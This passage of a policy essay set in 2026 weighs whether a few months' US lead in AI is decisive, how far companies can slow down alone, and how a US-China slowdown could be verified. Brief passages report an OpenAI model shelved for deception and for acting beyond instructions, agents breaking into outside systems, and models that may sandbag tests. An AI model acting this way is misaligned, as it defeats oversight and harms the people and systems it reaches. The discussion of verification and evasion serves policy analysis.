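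Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that the acceleration is much clearer when the chart includes Anthropic's unreleased models. METR is more guarded. After reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

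OpenAI's figures cover work that its researchers actually give to agents. OpenAI reported on 18 November that in October 2026 the agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of work, and the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at complex code for running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

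A research project is a long chain of such tasks. If an agent has a 46 per cent chance of succeeding at each task, it will complete five in a row only 2 per cent of the time. To have an even chance of completing all five, it would need a success rate of 87 per cent on each. Agents of this quality can speed up a research team considerably if a person repairs their failures, but they cannot replace the team.

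The futurist and author Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September 2026 can complete tasks of up to 26.7 hours 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. He blames the difference on benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work.

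Naam's argument is strong against forecasts that assume benchmark results describe real research. It is weaker as evidence about the pace of progress, because a company can get faster even if its agents often fail. His critics also say that some of OpenAI's tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be further ahead. He has little Anthropic data to answer them with, and he criticises the company for not publishing more.

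METR also found weak judgement in its own tests of AI models. Its staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on mathematics or code by checking its answers automatically, but choosing good research directions is much harder to train because it takes months to learn whether a choice was good.

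### The limits of chips and experiments

Even a perfect AI researcher would have to wait for its experiments. Suppose people spend 60 per cent of a project thinking and writing code, and the other 40 per cent waiting for chips to finish training runs. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project takes 46 per cent as long as before, so research is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did this work instantly, research would be only 2.5 times as fast.

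The agents also need chips, and chips that are running agents cannot run experiments at the same time. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up computing bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

AI might loosen this limit by choosing better experiments, learning more from small ones or making the training code more efficient. Anthropic's models are already very good at speeding up a small training program. The supply of chips is also growing. Bogaart and colleagues say new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. But new chips take time to manufacture and install, and a country that gains only three months may not have time to build much.

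If experiments are the bottleneck, the United States gains less from having a slightly better model and more from having most of the chips. An overnight takeoff also becomes less likely, and a steady widening of the gap more likely.

The public record shows no such widening so far. By Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. If only the leader were accelerating, the gap should have grown. Chinese companies may have kept up by distilling American models, or the real gap may be between unreleased models. On present evidence, AI is speeding up research substantially, at least at Anthropic, but not enough to make a three-month lead decisive. The evidence does not rule out such a lead becoming decisive soon.

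### From a better model to national power

Even a large lead in AI gives a country power only if it changes something outside the data centre. The CNAS report describes five ways AGI could cause such changes: economic growth, control over the information people see, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and political effects at home. It adds that AGI would have to do specific, valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might not always do so.

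How much growth a country loses by coming second depends on whether it gets the technology late or is shut out of it. In the earlier example, where the technology raises growth from 3 to 10 per cent a year, a country shut out for ten years ends up about half its rival's size. A country that gets the technology six months late falls about 3 per cent behind, and the gap then stops growing. The strongest claims about losing the race assume that the loser is shut out, but measurements so far show a delay.

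Klaassen and McDonald argue that adoption may matter more than being first. China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, while American private investment in AI in 2025 was 23 times China's, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The investment figure leaves out much of the money from Chinese state funds.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding used history to argue for prioritizing the adoption of new technology. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose faster because it spread machine tools and engineering skills more widely through its economy. But this took decades, and a follower might have less time to catch up if the technology improves itself.

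Military power usually takes even longer to change, because armed forces have to buy equipment, train people and rewrite their plans. In a 2025 RAND paper, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd noted that breakthroughs have rarely produced a "wonder weapon" with an immediate, decisive effect. How well an institution adopts a technology has usually mattered more than who had it first. Mitre and Predd still listed wonder weapons among the problems AGI could pose, giving the example of a cyberattack good enough to prevent the victim from striking back.

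A lead of a few months matters most today in cybersecurity. In tests by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The same approach failed against Chrome. Better American models can find flaws first, but once a fix is public, a model half a year behind can use it to work out an attack. The value of the lead therefore depends partly on how fast people install updates.

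Supporters of a pause point out that a lead gives no protection against loss of control over AI. Being first is also not always an advantage in domestic politics, because the country that automates fastest would face unemployment and unrest first.

### The nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years, the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, a technology that looked decisive. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. That lead was much longer than any current estimate of the American lead in AI.

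The United States gained less from its nuclear monopoly than the size of its lead might suggest. While the monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, backed a coup in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and blockaded West Berlin later that year. It also rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The bomb may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, but historians have no proof that Stalin was planning one.

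One reason was that a few bombs were not enough. During the Berlin blockade the United States had about 50, none of them assembled, and roughly 30 aircraft that could carry them. Another was that the government did not want to attack the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted, though some Americans did.

American officials also misjudged how long they had. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Soviet scientists tested one the following month, a copy of an American design that spies had supplied.

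AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that could make a lead more decisive. An AI could help design its successor and be copied in seconds, and one that disabled an enemy's weapons without killing millions of people would be more tempting to use than a bomb. But the copies would need chips, just as bombs needed plutonium. China also has nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, while the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945. To dominate China, the United States would have to disable nearly all of those missiles at once, and be confident enough of success to try. The nuclear case suggests that a long lead in one technology can leave a determined rival free to resist and catch up, though it does not show that AI could never make such domination possible.

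### Is China racing to AGI?

How much would be lost by slowing down also depends on what China is trying to build. The CNAS report considers four ways of interpreting Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a "messy and still-developing mix" of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and CNAS thinks it might never do so.

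Chinese policy documents mostly support this reading. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for the use of AI but no date for AGI. Adoption of AI agents and smart devices is meant to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and the areas listed for their use include industry, science and public services.

Some evidence points the other way. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Some company leaders have been more explicit. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence.

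China's spending is harder to interpret because export controls limit its access to chips. Its small share of the world's computing power could mean that the government has other priorities, or that it wants to race but cannot get the chips.

If the CNAS reading is right, Bessent's claim that China will not pause is less alarming than it sounds, because China would mostly carry on adopting AI. An American pause might still be unsafe, because Moonshot and DeepSeek would be only months behind and the Chinese government could decide to back an AGI project at any time. The event most likely to persuade it is probably a clear American success with AI self-improvement.

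### What would change the picture

There would be more reason to think a few months could be decisive if OpenAI's agents began to complete nine in ten of the longer tasks, including the coding they now mostly fail, or if METR's staff started using evaluations designed by an AI. If another estimate like METR's showed that Anthropic's pace had risen from twice to four or five times its old level without a similar rise in computing power, experiments would be a weaker limit on progress than sceptics expect.

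Outsiders can more easily track how far each new Chinese release trails the American models. If that gap grew from two months to four and then eight, American companies would be pulling away, which would strengthen both the case for keeping the lead and a rival's reasons for sabotage. It would also be a warning sign if a company stopped selling its best models and kept them for its own research, because public comparisons would then miss most of the gap.

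The evidence would point the other way if the pace stayed near double through 2027 while companies kept adding chips and Chinese models remained two to four months behind. If productivity grew slowly despite much better models, the case for putting adoption first would be stronger, and it would be easier to argue that the United States could accept losing some of its lead.

China's budgets and its use of chips would be better evidence of its aims than speeches. Pooling its scarce computing power in one secret national project would mean the government was racing, even if its official documents emphasized factories and public services. If it kept spreading its chips among many companies and ordinary uses even as American models improved, there would be less reason to fear that it would exploit an American slowdown to reach AGI first.

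## Whether companies can slow down without being required to

Even if China is not racing to AGI, an American company that slows down alone must still worry about its American competitors. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would only change who leads the field, because whoever carried on "could inherit the lead". Yet by the end of the year, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held back models they could have sold.

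### What slowing down costs

Anthropic has had to publish detailed accounts because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell to about 47 per cent, from about 144 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the slowdown down partly to weaker models. People disliked several of Anthropic's releases, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If he is right, a company that falls behind loses business within months.

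If a delayed model cut Anthropic's growth in the next quarter from 47 to 20 per cent, revenue would be $20.4 billion instead of $25 billion, and later growth would start from the lower figure.

Computing contracts make a long slowdown harder. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments not included in that total. The company would still owe this money if it stopped training new models, though it could use the chips to serve customers.

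A short delay would not ruin Anthropic. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of operating expenses at the third-quarter rate without any revenue.

OpenAI has less room to slow down. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures that Fortune reported in December, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In September it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Altman said OpenAI would not sell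 shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares it some pressure from the stock market, but it still needs outside funding while it loses money.

Anthropic's investors have little power to forbid a slowdown. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board, and that a company owned by the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for safety. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to succeed through recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will otherwise lose to its rivals.

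Researchers may leave a company that stops building new models. But more than a thousand AI employees asked for help with pacing in July, and some of them might prefer to work for a careful company.

### The written promises

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models by how dangerous they could be and set safeguards for each level. If the models outgrew the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

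OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The company promised not to release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk was still "critical". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under it, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model approached a dangerous ability before the protections were ready.

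Later versions gave the companies more freedom to respond to a careless rival:

| Policy | What the company may do if a rival moves first |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its own precautions depend on whether others take similar ones |
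| OpenAI, April 2025 | "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Continue, unless it believes it is leading and sees a significant risk of catastrophe |

OpenAI set conditions for relaxing its safeguards. It must first confirm that a rival has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

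The reasoning behind these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little once a rival has released something just as dangerous. This is a good argument about misuse, because a company protects few people by guarding its own model if criminals can already plan a cyberattack with a rival's unprotected one. But it applies poorly to loss of control, where each careless project is a separate danger. If two projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of producing a system that escapes, the second raises the combined chance from 10 to 19 per cent. Caution by the second developer would therefore prevent almost as much harm as if the first project did not exist.

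The clauses could also trigger one another. One reckless release would allow a second company to relax its safeguards, which might then give a third an excuse to do the same. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival would slow this process but not prevent it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version no longer requires a pause when safeguards are missing. It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, which include a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports with outside review. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was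 significant.

Anthropic is no longer bound by its own safety pauses, a change it blamed on "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

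Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded no company's safety commitments were worth anything.

The new policy gives outsiders more to examine. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and disputed parts of its reasoning. But disclosure does not stop a company from continuing, and the remaining promise to delay is easy to avoid because no company can see its rivals' unreleased models, so it can nearly always doubt that it is ahead. Anthropic can also change the policy at any time. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions between April and July.

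### Restraint and its price

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. People expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it showed high levels of deception. It also did more than people had asked, without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

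OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so cancelling the upgrade left it without a new top model for at most two months. During that time it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when the upgrade was cancelled. OpenAI's revenue was flat over roughly the same two months. The missing model may have been one reason, but no public evidence separates its effect from those of cheaper competitors or a change in demand.

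On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had also held back a model in April, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and its revenue still more than doubled that quarter. Holding back a model may cost little while customers are happy with the existing ones.

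Delaying a release protects the public from misuse but does less to prevent loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on a prototype that OpenAI had never released. A company that stops selling its best model can keep using it for research and may increase its lead. Competitors cannot easily tell whether such a company is being careful or secretive. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait partly deals with this, because it covers research inside the company.

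Anthropic has also accepted losses unrelated to speed. It refused to give the US military unrestricted lawful use of its models, because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) declared the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned investors it could lose customers over the dispute, whatever the courts decided.

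Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month as Trump's order. A company that turns down one customer, even the federal government, loses business from that customer and some others. If it pauses training, it could lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic was not willing to take that risk alone.

OpenAI appears to have given in to commercial pressure at least once. The *New York Times* reported on 29 September that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had confirmed the day before, shows that a safety team can win such an argument. But the decision came after a public disaster, when releasing another deceptive model would clearly have hurt the company too.

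### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to competitive pressure is a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods, attracts talented people and shows that responsible practices are affordable, so competitors adopt them too. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in those practices.

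Safety frameworks are the best evidence that AI companies follow a competitor's lead on safety. OpenAI published one three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind five months after OpenAI. But governments were also asking for them. Britain requested companies' safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Anthropic may have provided a template for frameworks its competitors would have had to write anyway.

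The later versions are harder to reconcile with a race to the top, since companies can imitate a leader's exceptions as well as its safeguards. Anthropic wrote its broader exception for careless rivals in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their own within six months. The dates don't prove that anyone copied Anthropic, either in these later versions or in the original promises.

The practices may have had more influence through legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53 in 2025, and laws in New York and Illinois. The Californian law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons, and the risk of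 being fined for breaking promises gives it some incentive to promise less.

Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has at times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and believes its record supports the strategy. Nobody can fully check that belief without knowing how fast and how carefully OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed.

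The 14-day wait is a better test of Amodei's account of the race to the top than the frameworks are, because a competitor would have to give something up to copy it. If he is right, at least one of OpenAI, Google and Meta should adopt a comparable limit during 2027 without a law requiring it.

### Why companies can't simply agree

If the leading companies slowed down together, none would lose its place to the others. But an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses.

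Wanting to improve safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to release models more slowly could face the same objection.

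The law allows some other kinds of cooperation. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it expects the others to follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would slow them all. Courts usually judge shared safety standards by their actual effect on competition, so agreeing on how to test a model for dangerous abilities carries much less legal risk than agreeing on when to release it.

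On 18 September, within a week of the industry leaders' calls for pacing, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will need evidence that the companies agreed on something, since similar public statements are not enough by themselves. OpenAI launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, within about two weeks of Altman's endorsement of pacing, which will not help the subscribers' case.

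Even a weak antitrust case can discourage companies from talking to one another. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Altman said companies didn't need to wait for a waiver to work on safety.

Companies can share test methods, report incidents and let in outside evaluators without an antitrust waiver. Agreeing to limit how fast they develop AI, or not to train models beyond a certain level, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI capabilities would probably need legal protection if companies adopted it by private agreement.

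Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions in November opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Sacks had already accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting a cartel. The experts' preference is reasonable for safety talks, where the companies mostly need to know what they may discuss. Guidance would do less for a joint slowdown, because even if the Justice Department tells companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan, their customers can still sue.

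### The White House accord

Eleven days after the subscribers sued, the White House brought the companies together itself. Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

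1. Controls inside the company monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. They should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

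The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the industry to police itself, but it created no new legal requirements. It also does not protect the companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that government officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

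The controls could still help. Outside evaluators might have noticed the July break-in sooner than OpenAI did, and a board committee could have asked why executives dismissed the earlier warnings. But a company could follow all four steps without slowing down. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop their own models, did not sign.

The signatories disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

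In October Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei was still asking for legislation two months after he signed the accord. In June he had proposed mandatory outside testing and a government power, modelled on aircraft regulation, to block dangerous models. Unlike a voluntary promise, these rules would have bound Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic.

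## Whether the United States and China could verify a slowdown

The legislation Amodei wants would bind Anthropic's American competitors but not Chinese companies. To slow both countries down, their governments would need an agreement and some way for each to check that the other was keeping it. In the worked example earlier, a country with a moderate fear of its rival (*e* = 0.2) should pause only if it is at least 70 per cent sure that the rival will pause too. Promises alone are unlikely to give either government that much confidence.

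### What an agreement could limit

Negotiators could limit how many chips each country has, how large its training runs are, what its models can do, or how much AI research it hands over to AI systems. Each of these is harder for an outsider to observe than the one before.

| What the agreement limits | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales records, large data centres |
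| Training runs | Little without inspectors or monitoring devices on the site |
| Capabilities | Test results, for the models a developer hands over |
| Automated research | Almost nothing without the developer's own logs |

A limit on capabilities most directly targets the dangers people fear, but it is hard to verify. A developer can hide its best model from the testers, and a model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly. A limit on automated AI research is even harder to verify, because an agent that writes code for the next AI model uses the same chips and software as one that writes code for a bank.

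Much of the work on verification builds on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), in which the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit designed a system for monitoring large training runs. Three later studies differ mainly in emphasis. Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at Oxford found in 2025 that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology. A RAND study by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also from 2025, describes six largely independent layers of checks on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices these checks need. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI also think the best technical tools are not ready, but point out that governments could compensate by giving each other more access, for example through physical inspections.

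### Chip registers

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. Few factories can make such chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and notice if a company had many more than it declared.

The register would miss chips that had disappeared before it began. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American sales records would also miss Huawei's chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese customers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, while China tries to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A useful register would therefore also need inspectors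 at Chinese factories.

Sellers already keep much of the necessary information, so governments could start registering new chips fairly soon. If the world's computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, chips made before the register began would supply only a quarter of it after 18 months. But those older chips would still work, and anyone with enough of them could cheat, however small their share of the world's total.

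### Satellites and electricity

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s uses about 140 megawatts, including cooling. Commercial satellites can photograph the substations, power lines and rows of cooling equipment it needs. Infrared images can show that a building is giving off heat, and electricity records, where a government can get them, show how much power it draws. Epoch AI already uses satellite pictures and building permits to track the construction of large data centres.

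The most readily available check is to look for large data centres using satellite images and signs of heavy power use, which governments can already do without asking permission. This works badly against a builder who expects to be watched. A large aluminium smelter can use several hundred megawatts, so a data centre next to one might not stand out on the grid. A government could also put its chips underground or divide them among many ordinary buildings. Even when a data centre is found, satellite images don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

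### Inspections

Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the register and see how they are connected. They can examine a random sample rather than every chip. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are running a forbidden job. If inspectors examine 300 chosen at random, and can tell what each is doing, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is running the forbidden job.

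Inspectors have no chance of finding the 1,000 chips if they are in an undeclared building. Inspections therefore work best when satellite images or informants point to other sites and the agreement lets inspectors visit them at short notice. Speed matters because, in Fudenberg and Koh's race model, the temptation to cheat grows with the time a rival needs to detect it.

Counting chips requires no new technology, but it is politically difficult because companies and armed forces would have to let foreigners into buildings that contain secrets. Finding out what a chip is doing without learning those secrets is a separate problem that requires equipment.

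### Devices on chips

Some of that equipment could be inside the chip. To check a chip's location, a trusted computer sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because a bad connection can also cause the delay. By December 2025 Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to use.

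Other devices would sit on the network cables between chips and measure traffic without reading it. This could help distinguish training from serving customers, because thousands of chips constantly exchange updates in an ordinary large training run, while chips that serve customers can work in much smaller groups. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for a customer. Researchers are also learning to train models across distant sites with less communication.

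It is harder to make monitoring devices that both governments would trust. A government that owns the chips can open them, tamper with the devices or feed them false signals. It may also suspect that the devices are being used to spy on it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation. Governments would find it easier to accept devices that are separate from the chip and that engineers from both countries could design and take apart, but nobody has shown that such devices would withstand a determined attack by a state.

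### Records of training runs

Shavit's design lets inspectors check how a developer has used its chips. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and the developer keeps a transcript of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors later pick some fingerprints and ask for the transcripts of the runs that produced them. They rerun short stretches of those runs on computers both sides trust. If the results match, the developer has probably told the truth about how it used those chips.

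The method detects undeclared runs and runs larger than the developer declared, provided they used monitored chips. Repeating a calculation on AI chips can give slightly different results, so inspectors must allow some error, which a developer can try to use to conceal cheating. The transcripts also contain a company's most valuable secrets. Companies already keep many of these records for their own use, but rival governments have never relied on them.

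### Whistleblowers

People can report what machines miss, such as a hidden site or an order to falsify records. As with inspections, many small chances of detection add up to a large one. If a secret project employs 300 people and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 95 per cent. The true figure would be lower, because colleagues watched by the same guards tend to stay silent together.

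This check could weaken as AI improves, because automated research reduces the number of people who could reveal a violation. If agents did most of the work, 30 people might be enough, and the chance of a report would fall to 26 per cent. Automated research is also what the two governments would most want an agreement to limit.

California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report serious dangers to American authorities. But telling a foreign inspector about a secret government project would probably be a crime in both the United States and China. An agreement would have to legalize such disclosures and offer informants and their families somewhere safe to live.

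### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and one government wants to secretly complete such a run within a year. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-managed run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year, so the government needs roughly 79,000 of them.

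Better algorithms reduce the number. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the cluster needed for the same ability shrinks quickly:

| Years of further research | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79,000 | 111 MW |
| 1 | 26,000 | 37 MW |
| 2 | 8,800 | 12 MW |
| 3 | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 4 | 980 | 1.4 MW |
| 5 | 330 | 0.5 MW |

At first the hidden cluster uses as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes, and satellites have a reasonable chance of finding it. After four years it has about 120 servers, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse. By then only inspectors with good information, or an informant, are likely to find it. Newer chips would make the cluster smaller still, and a government willing to wait could use a third as many chips for three years.

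Smugglers could obtain enough chips for even the first row. MIRI's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per H100. At that price, the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case would contain about 80,000 of them.

Cheating is harder than the table suggests, for two reasons. Developers use a lot of computing power for experiments before a final run, and if those experiments took four-fifths of the total, the first cluster would need almost 400,000 chips. The rate of improvement might also fall if the agreement restricted research, as MIRI wants, or reduced the number of large experiments anyone could run. But a government that stole or read about other people's discoveries would need fewer experiments of its own.

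MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips is tight now but would soon become less restrictive. By the same calculation, 16 H100s would need about five years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of research at the present rate, they could train an equally capable model in under seven months.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

No such agreement is under negotiation. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI moved up the agenda each time. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments were discussing limits on AI. They held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to warn each other of AI incidents but kept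 chip export controls out of the discussion.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was less interested in limits. He wrote about AI that day, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said that this was China's position as well, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

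The two governments then published separate accounts of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
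| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
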